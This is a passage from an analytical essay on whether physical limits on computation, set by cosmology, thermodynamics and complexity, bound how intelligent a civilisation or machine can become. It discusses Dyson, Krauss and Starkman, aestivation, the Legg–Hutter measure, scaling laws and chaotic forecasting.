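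Their figure counts bits that require energy, and a reversible computer could perform many operations for each of those bits, though errors would still use up some of them. With one error in 10^10 operations and the error-correction overhead that Reilly and Lloyd calculated, 1.35 × 10^120 bits would allow about 4 × 10^128 operations. Lower error rates would raise that number, but it stays finite as long as errors cannot be eliminated entirely.

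In *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, Ćirković and Radujkov estimate how much information a civilisation could process using only the matter of its own planetary system. They multiply the system's mass by c² and divide by the energy needed to process one bit at today's background temperature of 2.73 K. This gives 7 × 10^69 bits per solar mass, multiplied by the fraction of the mass-energy that the civilisation can extract. They think that fraction could be somewhat over a half at best. The estimate leaves out reversible computing.

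This figure is 50 orders of magnitude below Krauss and Starkman's total. The additional matter accounts for 20 of these, and the other 30 come from the assumption that the computing takes place near the universe's final temperature instead of today's. At that final temperature, a single solar mass would be enough for about 7 × 10^99 bits. By these estimates, waiting for the universe to cool would add more to a civilisation's total than using the matter of every galaxy within reach.

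Expansion looks more productive if nothing has to be sent back. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could eventually reach 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms of matter, including dark matter. That is about 60 times the mass-energy in Krauss and Starkman's budget. Most of the settlements would permanently lose contact with each other, leaving isolated civilisations, each with its own finite total.

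### Thinking forever on a finite supply

Before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, a finite supply of energy seemed able to support an unlimited amount of thought. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) argued that life could continue forever on a limited store of energy in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He hoped the physical world would turn out to be inexhaustible, as Gödel had shown mathematics to be.

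The scheme rests on a scaling rule, which Krauss and Starkman restate with its equations in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000). According to Dyson, a copy of a living creature with every energy halved, in surroundings at half the temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed. Subjective time is therefore proportional to temperature multiplied by physical time.

Each moment of experience produces a fixed amount of entropy, which Dyson put at about 10^23 bits for a human being. Getting rid of that entropy takes energy in proportion to the temperature. At half the temperature, a moment requires half as much energy and lasts twice as long, so a creature uses a quarter of the power. If it keeps getting colder, it might experience infinitely many moments on a finite supply of energy.

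Dyson saw that waste heat would be an obstacle. A creature's heat production falls with the square of its temperature, but the rate at which its electrons can radiate heat falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. He proposed that the creature hibernate, spending a shrinking fraction of the time awake and continuing to radiate heat while it sleeps.

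If the temperature falls as t^(-p) and the fraction of time awake falls at the same rate, subjective time accumulates at a rate proportional to t^(-2p) and energy is used at a rate proportional to t^(-3p). Over all future time, total subjective time is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and total energy use is finite if p is greater than 1/3. Any p that meets both conditions therefore gives unlimited subjective time for a finite amount of energy. With p = 0.4, for example, total subjective time grows as t^0.2, so it doubles whenever the universe becomes 32 times older.

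This scheme fails in a universe with a cosmological constant, because the temperature stops falling at 2.7 × 10^-30 K. After that, each moment of thought requires a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite energy supply can sustain only a finite number of moments. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his scheme fails if the universe's expansion continues to accelerate.

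Krauss and Starkman argue that in any expanding universe, a creature could not keep thinking forever by hibernating. It would need an alarm clock, which uses energy and would eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. The creature would also lose thermal contact with its surroundings, because it would only ever receive a finite number of photons from the background radiation. And a finite amount of matter can store only a finite number of bits, so to think new thoughts indefinitely the creature would have to erase old ones, which uses energy. Otherwise it could only shuffle the same data forever, which Krauss and Starkman do not count as life.

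Dyson replied that the core of his argument still holds if life is analogue, working with continuous quantities instead of bits. This may answer the objection about energy, but it doesn't solve the memory problem. Sandberg had already pointed out that the Bekenstein bound applies to analogue memory too. A mind confined to a finite region must eventually repeat itself. To avoid this, it would have to keep expanding, and messages between its distant parts would require more and more resources. The memory objection seems the strongest of these, because it doesn't depend on how the mind gets its energy or wakes itself up.

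The physicist Frank Tipler proposed a scenario in which the universe collapses. As Sandberg describes it, an uneven collapse would release energy faster than the temperature rises, which would allow infinitely many operations before the end. But present evidence suggests that the universe will keep expanding, and even if it did collapse, quantum gravity might halt the collapse before that many operations could be done.

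### Waiting for a colder universe

If computing takes less energy as the universe cools, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible has a reason to wait. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The background radiation will reach its final temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. The mass-energy of the Earth could then erase more bits than that of the whole observable universe could now. They suggest this may be why nobody has seen any aliens, since older civilisations could have claimed their territory long ago and become dormant.

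But a computer also heats itself, so the factor of 10^30 applies only if the computer runs extremely slowly. Sandberg and colleagues calculate this for a civilisation that burns the ordinary matter of a supercluster and has a radiator as large as the supercluster.

| Time to use up the energy | Working temperature | Bits erased in total | Gain over computing at 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 years | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | about 10^90 | 4 × 10^5 |
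| 5.7 × 10^44 years | 10^-8 K | 10^93 | 3 × 10^8 |
| roughly 10^130 years | about 10^-30 K | 10^115 | about 10^30 |

The printed total for the top row is 10^80 bits, but the printed power, temperature and duration give about 10^90. The top row assumes that the civilisation has to finish before protons decay. Nobody has observed this decay, but many theories predict it, and it would eventually destroy all ordinary matter. With that deadline, the gain from waiting is a factor of a few hundred thousand, far less than 10^30. In the bottom row, the civilisation would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from each erased bit.

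Krauss and Starkman assume the same final temperature in deriving their limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Even a radiator the size of a supercluster would take more than 10^130 years to release that much entropy. Their figure is a valid upper bound, but the effective ceiling must be many orders of magnitude lower unless matter lasts that long.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilisation has no reason at this stage to wait for the universe to cool. They point out that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is kT ln 2, with T the background temperature, only if the entropy goes into the background. Today's universe is full of matter far from equilibrium that could absorb the entropy instead.

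An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power a device that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cold body, until both bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased equals the increase in the two bodies' total entropy and doesn't depend on the background temperature. A civilisation can therefore use this capacity now without losing anything later, as long as it keeps the entropy in matter it controls.

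Waiting pays only once all the matter within reach has come to the same temperature. At that point the one remaining resource is the difference between this matter and the colder background. If T_R is the temperature of the matter and T that of the background, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T).

This comes to 6.7 when the matter is ten times as hot as the background, and to 992 when it is a thousand times as hot. A civilisation that used up the temperature difference at the earlier moment, when the ratio was ten, would lose more than 99 per cent of what it could have had. Bennett and colleagues argue that even then it would not have to stay inactive. It could enclose some of the background radiation in a large container, use that as another place to put entropy, and repeat this until it had taken over all the matter available.

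Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that a civilisation could erase information by using up something other than energy, but assumed that making a reserve of it would itself take work. Bennett and colleagues seem to be right that the existing disequilibrium of stars, gas and planets is already such a reserve. Their objection weakens aestivation as an explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations, since a civilisation would lose nothing by starting early. The total amount of computing would still be finite, and a civilisation that had used up everything else could still get the late bonus. Bennett and colleagues add that their model of the background is crude, so it is unclear whether even this bonus would exist in a realistic cosmology.

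### If dark energy is not constant

Most of these limits depend on the cosmological constant, which is only the simplest explanation for the accelerating expansion of the universe. Physicists call whatever causes the acceleration "dark energy". *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) notes that the fate of intelligence depends on how dark energy behaves over time, and that life eventually dies out in most of the competing models.

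The evidence that dark energy is constant has become less secure. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has weakened over the past few billion years. When combined with other data, its map favoured changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars was included. Physicists usually require five standard deviations before claiming a discovery.

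If dark energy weakens and then settles at a lower value, the horizon will be wider and the final temperature lower, so total computation will be larger but still finite. If it fades to nothing, the temperature has no lower limit. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney (2002) found that life could persist indefinitely in some models where something other than a cosmological constant drives the acceleration. If dark energy grows stronger, the horizon's temperature rises with time, so a civilisation would do better to compute early. Krauss and Starkman find much stricter limits in this case than for a cosmological constant.

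Krauss and Starkman argue that the supply of energy is finite even without a cosmological constant. Matter thins out as space expands, and beyond a certain distance the expansion overcomes the gravity of any machine built to pull matter in. The region under the machine's influence could keep growing only in a flat universe consisting mostly of matter, and then everything would end up in a black hole. They admit that exotic effects of gravity, such as the creation of new universes, might avoid this limit, but consider these far more speculative.

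So Premise 2 is very likely true if dark energy is constant, and less certain if it fades. Measurements of past expansion cannot settle what dark energy will do in a trillion years. Over any finite period, the premise holds regardless of cosmology, because a civilisation can use only the matter its probes have had time to reach. Its total computing could be infinite only over an endless future.

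## Whether a limit on computing is a limit on intelligence

Premise 3, that a limit on computing also limits achievement, would be false if better programs could always get more out of the same hardware. Testing the premise requires a definition of intelligence that applies to any machine, and one of the most general comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

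Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a simulated economy. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π).

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V_μ(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 2^-10, or 1/1,024, and one with a thirty-bit program about one in a billion. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

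Hutter (2012) explains in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that an agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest average reward across those programs. No computer can do this, because it would have to solve Turing's halting problem to know which of the programs ever produce an answer. Real machines can keep getting closer to AIXI's score without reaching it.

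By this definition, intelligence has an upper limit even for a computer with unlimited speed and memory. But Premise 3 requires a limit that comes from finite computing, which a simple counting argument provides.

A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. Suppose it is deterministic and can receive only a finite number of different inputs at each step. Its program then only has to specify, for each combination of state and input, what the machine outputs and which state it enters next. There are finitely many such specifications, so at least one has the highest score. Better software can raise the machine's score only up to that maximum. The machine could also use a notebook or a second computer, but their memory counts towards the total that Premise 2 limits.

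This argument works for any way of scoring agents, and it seems sufficient for Premise 3. Hutter reaches a similar view less formally, finding an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible even if algorithms keep improving.

In practice, though, the result is weak. The ultimate laptop's memory could hold any one of about 2^(2 × 10^31) different programs, and the counting argument doesn't show how to find the best one or how good it is. Software could keep improving for a very long time after hardware stops.

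### Speed and intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, agents take turns with their environments. An agent that needs a century for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second each. A limit on operations per second, such as Lloyd's, therefore doesn't restrict an agent's score, though a limit on memory does.

Hutter separates speed from intelligence by imagining a virtual world running on computers that get faster. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up equally, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. If only one agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions. Hutter suspects this improvement has a limit, because the agent still has only a limited amount of information. A physicist who thought a million times faster would still have to wait for an experiment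 to finish.

If a civilisation uses its extra computing to run more minds instead, each individual's intelligence stays bounded. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make better decisions.

Most real environments keep changing while an agent thinks. A chess player who runs out of time loses, however good the next move would have been. When a task has a deadline, a limit on computing speed restricts what an agent can achieve. How much it does so depends on the deadline and on whether the task requires many steps in sequence.

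### Games with and without a reachable optimum

Programs that play tic-tac-toe against themselves easily learn never to lose. After that, as in checkers, a faster computer can't improve their results. Chess has a perfect strategy too. At each turn, the player would search every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. No existing computer can complete this search. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

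Rough estimates support him. Chess has around 5 × 10^44 legal positions, and a table with the correct result for each would take about 10^45 bits. At one bit per atomic nucleus, the table would fit into 10^20 kilograms of matter, the mass of a large asteroid. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far more than the 1.35 × 10^120 bits that Krauss and Starkman calculate as the most a civilisation could ever process. A shortcut might avoid the need to check most positions, but no known shortcut is good enough.

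Computing therefore limits how well a machine can play Go, while the rules of tic-tac-toe limit play before computing does. Premise 3 is true in both cases but matters in practice only for tasks like Go. Go also gets harder on larger boards. If players were ranked by the largest board on which they can play perfectly, the ranking would in theory have no top, and only finite computing would stop a real player from rising further. Hutter allows that the real world may be similarly open-ended, in which case intelligence might have no upper limit except the one set by resources, but he says this argument is hard to make rigorous.

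### What "bounded" means when the choice of scale is open

Suppose a chess program's intelligence I is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect play. Hutter points out that one could also measure it as 1/(1 − I). As the program approaches perfect play, its score approaches 1 on the first scale and infinity on the second, even though both scales describe the same games.

He finds the first scale more plausible because an increase of 0.001 should be a tiny gain wherever it occurs. But he concedes that among very advanced agents, a tiny difference might decide which survives. Legg and Hutter's weights can make important differences look tiny. A game whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10^-301, so mastering it would hardly change an agent's score, however valuable the skill might be.

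If I is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly, and its failures are independent, then the second scale, 1/(1 − I), also has a natural meaning as the average number of tasks per failure. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses a similar measure, the mean time between failures, to show how an infinite score can describe an unremarkable event.

| Share of tasks completed correctly | Tasks per failure | Logarithm of tasks per failure |
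|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

If an agent moves down the first three rows at one row a year, its progress is slowing when measured by the first column, exponential by the second and steady by the third. Ord compares the infinity in the last row to one in Karl Schwarzschild's equations for a black hole. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, at the black hole's edge, came from his choice of coordinates and not from anything physical.

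Ord applies this to the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. It estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems.

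Chess ratings involve a similar choice. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and Ord explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength. In the usual units, an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning, and it's unclear which description is better.

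Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Elo and the odds of winning are similar. The share of correct answers and the number of tasks per failure are not, because the share cannot exceed 100% while the number of tasks per failure can grow without limit. Whether intelligence is bounded can therefore depend on how it is measured.

The ranking of agents is more robust, because it stays the same under any change of scale that preserves order, including Hutter's. One can therefore define a ceiling without choosing a scale, as the existence of an agent that no other agent with the same resources outranks. The counting argument shows that any finite machine has such a ceiling. But the size of a gain has no meaning without a scale, which is a serious problem for Premise 5.

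Even the ranking of agents depends on the choice of programming language, because an environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, which varies with the language. If the language changes, two agents that do well in different environments may swap places in the ranking. A given machine would still have a best program, but it might be a different one.

### How much room there is above humans

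A ceiling only slightly above human intelligence would matter much more to people today than a distant one. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the intelligence explosion, Chalmers (2010) argues that machines will eventually surpass the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse, unless something like a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it.

Hutter lists the structural obstacles that Chalmers discusses, including limits in the space of possible minds, diminishing returns, and local maxima (designs that no small change can improve). If humans were already near the top of the space of possible minds, machines could not get far ahead. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but he thinks human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

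The physics supports him on processing. Even if each of the brain's synaptic operations equals a thousand elementary ones, a kilogram of atoms running at Lloyd's rate of 10^40 operations per second would be more than twenty orders of magnitude faster than the brain. It would still be about four orders of magnitude faster if it erased a bit at every step and could cool itself only by radiation.

But Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as independent, so that running the same mind faster does not make it more intelligent. A large gap in processing therefore implies a large gap in intelligence only if more processing allows better thinking. Programs now beat the best human players at chess and Go, which is evidence that it can in at least some domains.

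Hutter instead argues from a comparison with animals. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that speed alone does not explain, and he knows of no good reason why this progression should end near the human level. He also considers the possibility that people are already close to optimal at achieving their goals, since behaviour that seems irrational often makes sense once one identifies the right goal. He doubts this but cannot rule it out. I think there is probably considerable room for improvement on human performance in chess-like tasks, but the evidence is much weaker for goals in general.

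### Deutsch's claim that humans are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch expects that no machine will be more intelligent than humans in any fundamental sense. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that the human brain is a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, limited only by speed and memory. People can overcome both limits by adding hardware. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

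Deutsch considers the objection that some concepts might require special hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees believes aliens might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that every part of a brain works through electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so a person could acquire any part their brain lacked.

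If Deutsch is right, Premise 3 becomes easier to defend, because physics limits speed and memory. He concedes to Patel that nobody could solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object if it has enough time and memory. A civilisation with finite resources can't always meet that condition.

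Patel doubts that people can easily expand the memory and speed of their brains. He also cites a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether those adults could invent the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch attributes such differences mostly to culture and motivation, which he counts as software. Patel answers that the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch suggests that some unknown factor, such as how adults react to a child's appearance, might explain the correlation. That is possible, but he doesn't identify the factor, so the twin studies remain evidence against his view.

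The more important problem for his claim is that universality concerns which programs a machine can run once it has them. A laptop with a strong chess program and one without it are equally universal, but only one plays chess well. They would also get different scores on Legg and Hutter's measure. A patient person could carry out every step of a program that designs a new drug without understanding why the drug works. An intelligent agent has to find good programs or explanations, and minds could differ greatly in how well they do this.

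Deutsch could reply that humans can acquire better software too, so no gap has to be permanent. But finding or learning it takes time, and a person might need far more hardware to run it. Hutter expects that the artificial part of such an augmented mind would come to dominate and eventually make the biological brain superfluous. Deutsch's argument may show that humans could catch up with more intelligent minds by changing themselves, but it doesn't show that unaugmented humans are already near the ceiling.

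### Attempts to tie intelligence to energy

Computing needs energy, so several researchers have tried to derive limits on intelligence from thermodynamics. In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) divides a system's power consumption by its intelligence. Perrier measures intelligence as a weighted total of performance on a finite list of tasks, because nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score in practice.

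The derivation is short. Suppose that a system needs at least N irreversible bit operations during a time τ. By Landauer's principle, they use at least NkT ln 2 of energy. Real hardware uses F times as much, where F is an overhead factor that depends, for example, on how often the machine moves data in and out of memory. Perrier then assumes that the system's intelligence I is at most αN, where α is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield. Dividing power by intelligence gives

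P/I ≥ FkT ln 2 / (ατ).

The argument for a ceiling depends mostly on the assumption that intelligence requires irreversible operations. Perrier argues that planning involves comparing possible futures and then merging or overwriting them in memory. Bennett's method is a counterexample, since a reversible computer could compare the same futures, keep the chosen plan and clear away the rest by running the program backwards instead of erasing them. Perrier acknowledges that the link between intelligence and irreversibility is an assumption and that its limits are unclear.

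The formula also contains no maximum for α. Better algorithms could raise it, so the theorem sets no ceiling on intelligence for a given power supply unless something else limits α. The ratio depends, too, on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose one system scores 0.9 using 10 watts and another scores 0.99 using 20 watts. The first is more efficient because it uses about 11 watts per unit, while the second uses about 20. On Hutter's alternative scale, their scores are 10 and 100, which makes the second system five times as efficient.

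In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose two measures of intelligence in bits per joule, rather than a single score. The first is the amount of new information about the structure of an environment that an agent stores in its memory, divided by the energy it uses. They call this stored structure "epiplexity". The second is "empowerment" per joule, where empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of three bits.

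They derive a limit for epiplexity in two steps. First, an agent cannot learn more about the hidden structure of its environment than it learns about the data that reveal that structure. Second, if the agent reuses its memory in repeated cycles, each bit it learns about the data releases at least kT ln 2 of heat on average. At 300 K, such an agent can therefore learn at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat.

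This limit disappears if we ignore the energy needed to prepare blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi describe a reversible machine that copies n bits of information about its environment into n blank bits and releases almost no heat. A fair comparison has to include the energy used to prepare those blank bits. A civilisation as a whole has no outside supplier of blank memory, so the limit applies to repeated learning.

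Takahashi and Hayashi call such limits "conceptual yardsticks" because present machines are far from reaching them. They compare two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and one billion parameters. In a standard test, the larger model needs 2.98 bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word), compared with 3.44 for the smaller one. This saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so each extra joule saved about 0.1 bits.

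That is roughly 21 orders of magnitude below the Landauer scale, but the comparison is loose. Better text compression is only a stand-in for knowledge of the environment's structure, and the billion-token figure is arbitrary. With ten times as much text, the same two models would score one bit per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that their numbers depend on such conventions and recommend using the numbers to compare systems on the same test. They attribute the current gap to algorithms and engineering losses, so the thermodynamic limit doesn't explain why today's models stop improving where they do.

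Bits per joule also don't measure whether the information is useful. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, argues that a thermodynamic measure of intelligence should count only information that helps a system predict or control what matters to it. He illustrates this with three simple agents. Each sees two random bits, only one of which determines the correct action. The heat in the table is the theoretical minimum for eight rounds of training, and the last column gives the average success in 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information.

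| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Heat in units of kT ln 2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Memorises every case | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.54 |
| Memorises the irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0.00 |

The agent that memorises every case stores the most information but does worse than the one that learns the rule. The first and third agents store the same amount and release the same heat, but one always succeeds and the other always fails. The same physical limits on memory and energy apply to all three.

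Djordjevic therefore separates capability from the efficiency of learning. A trained system that has stopped learning acquires no bits per joule, but it may still perform well across many environments. A thermodynamic limit on learning sets the minimum energy a civilisation must use to acquire a given amount of knowledge. How much the civilisation can achieve with that knowledge depends on what the knowledge is about and how well its programs use it.

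## What extra computing buys on hard problems

How much extra computing helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If a civilisation can solve a problem only by trying every possibility, even 33 orders of magnitude more computing lets it solve only slightly larger versions. The same increase lets it solve problems billions of times larger when the work grows slowly with size.

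### Trying every possibility

A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2^n possible combinations. If only one of them works, each extra choice doubles the work of searching through them. A machine that performs 10^18 operations per second completes about 3 × 10^25 of them in a year. If it can test one combination per operation, which is generous, it can try about 2^85 combinations, enough for 85 choices. The ultimate laptop could try about 2^193 in a year. The 10^120 operations that Lloyd estimated for the whole history of the visible universe would be enough to try about 2^399.

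The laptop is nearly 33 orders of magnitude faster than the first machine, but the extra speed adds only about 109 choices (the exact exponents are 84.7 and 193.4). If testing a combination takes a million operations instead of one, all three exponents fall by 20, and the differences between them stay the same.

Encryption shows how little this speed can help. The first machine would need about 10 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, while the laptop would need less than a trillionth of a second. But doubling the key's length to 256 bits would increase the laptop's time to 7 × 10^18 years. Planning is similarly difficult when nothing rules out bad options early. If each step has ten options, in a year the first machine can examine every 25-step plan and the laptop every 58-step plan.

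A quantum computer can search faster with a method that the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996. The computer starts in an equal combination of all N candidates. Each candidate has an amplitude, which starts at 1/√N and whose square is the probability that a measurement finds that candidate. One round reverses the sign of the correct candidate's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. This raises the correct amplitude by about 2/√N and slightly lowers the others. After about 0.8√N rounds, the correct amplitude is close to 1, so a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer.

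Grover's method, a quantum search algorithm, can search 2^170 candidates in about 2^85 rounds, so it doubles the number of binary choices a machine can handle in that many rounds, from 85 to 170. Theorists have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better without some clue to where the answer lies.

The full doubling also requires the machine to perform all its rounds one after another. Dividing the search among a hundred quantum computers makes it only ten times faster. This limits the ultimate laptop, which gets its speed from about 2 × 10^31 bits working in parallel, each flipping about 2^89 times a year. Even if every bit could run its own search, the laptop would cover at most about 2^283 candidates in a year, compared with 2^387 for a machine that performed the same total number of flips one after another.

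### Structure and better methods

Most practical problems have more structure to exploit than guessing a key does. In the travelling salesman problem, there are roughly 10^386,500 possible routes through 85,900 points, more than any physical computer could check. Yet in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through a set of that size, and proved it was the shortest, using about 136 years of processor time. Their program ruled out vast groups of routes as too long without examining each one. Finding a route within a few per cent of the shortest takes far less computing.

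In a similar case, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone, and one estimate put the requirement at 10^30 years of records. AI weather models now learn from about 40 years of data and beat the best physics-based models on many measures, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day closely matching today. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how the weather changes from one step to the next, and can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to storms in another. The better method accounts for only part of the 28 orders of magnitude between the two figures, since Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the estimate also rested on doubtful assumptions.

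Many problems have known methods that run in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. The table below shows the largest problem each machine could solve in a year.

| Operations needed for size n | At 10^18 per second | Ultimate laptop | Gain |
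|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 85 | 193 | about 109 more |
| n³ | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^10 times as large |
| n² | 6 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^16 times as large |

A better method can move a problem from the first row to another, which helps far more than any possible hardware improvement. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems must stay in the first row, although most computer scientists expect them to take more than polynomial time.

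### Game strength and the loss of language models

Programs that learn usually improve by a roughly constant amount each time their computing grows tenfold. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones trained many programs to play the board game Hex. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised their strength by about 500 Elo points, until they played perfectly. Perfect play took about seven times as much computation each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that held far beyond the small boards he tested, 33 orders of magnitude more computation would allow perfect play on a board only about 39 rows and columns larger.

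As with chess ratings, whether such progress counts as slow depends partly on the scale used. An extra 500 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 18, so measured by those odds, Jones's programs improved slightly faster than their computing grew.

Language models have a clearer limit. Researchers measure them by their loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a tenfold increase in computing lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a term that never shrinks:

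loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. A later reanalysis put it nearer 1.82, so its exact value is uncertain.

By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text has a loss of about 1.94. Making both numbers a thousand times larger takes a million times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.72. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from 14 to 18 per cent, and even unlimited computing and text would raise it only to about 18.5 per cent. The larger model would also need 1.4 × 10^15 tokens, which may be more text than people have ever made public.

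These fits describe earlier systems. The newest ones also gain from extra computing while they work on an answer. But Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that researchers still usually find diminishing returns in loss. For AI weather models, Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that researchers have only early empirical estimates of how accuracy grows with data, and no theory of it yet.

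More computing helps only if the program can use it. Hutter observes that some search and planning programs would reach the best possible result with unlimited computing, while programs applied to realistic learning problems tend to level off below it.

### Forecasting a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts with an error of size e₀ remains useful for a time proportional to log(a/e₀), where a is the largest error the forecaster can accept. Each tenfold gain in initial precision therefore extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

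Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly errors grow for a ball bouncing between three round pegs with a radius of 2 centimetres, set 5 centimetres apart. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its intended path, it hits a different part of the curved peg and leaves at a different angle. By the time it reaches the next peg, the error is at least five times as large. An initial error the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, so the ball may miss the next peg. Aiming with atomic precision instead of to a tenth of a millimetre is a millionfold improvement, but it adds fewer than nine predictable bounces.

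Heninger says quantum mechanics makes it impossible to position the ball more precisely than the size of an atom. That seems too strict, because Heisenberg's principle restricts heavy objects much less. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it allows a precision of about 10^-17 metres. But this extra precision would only raise the limit from 12 bounces to about 22, and in practice the vibrating atoms in the pegs would spoil the prediction before then.

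Weather is harder to forecast because it involves motion at many scales. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated that forecasts of daily weather are useful about 10 days ahead, up from 7 three decades earlier. They ran a leading European model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. Reducing the uncertainty in those conditions to a tenth of its present level extended forecasts by up to five days. Even then, simulations of a European cold spell in January 2016 differed from one another after 15 days almost as much as random days from the same season.

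A second tenfold improvement might add less than the first. Small eddies in the air change faster than large ones, so errors in them spread quickly to the next larger size. In standard turbulence theory, halving an eddy's size cuts the time for this step to 63 per cent. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) describes these times as a geometric series. The sum 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … never exceeds about 2.7, so however small the first error is, it reaches the largest eddies within about 2.7 times as long as the slowest step takes.

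Molecular motion may be enough to start this process. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues simulated its effect in a simplified model of turbulence (*Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, 2024). By their formula, with values typical of air near the ground, metre-sized eddies become unpredictable after about 10 seconds and kilometre-sized ones after about 17 minutes. Weather systems are much larger and last longer. Nobody has confirmed the result with the full equations of fluid motion, which take too much computing to solve at the relevant scales.

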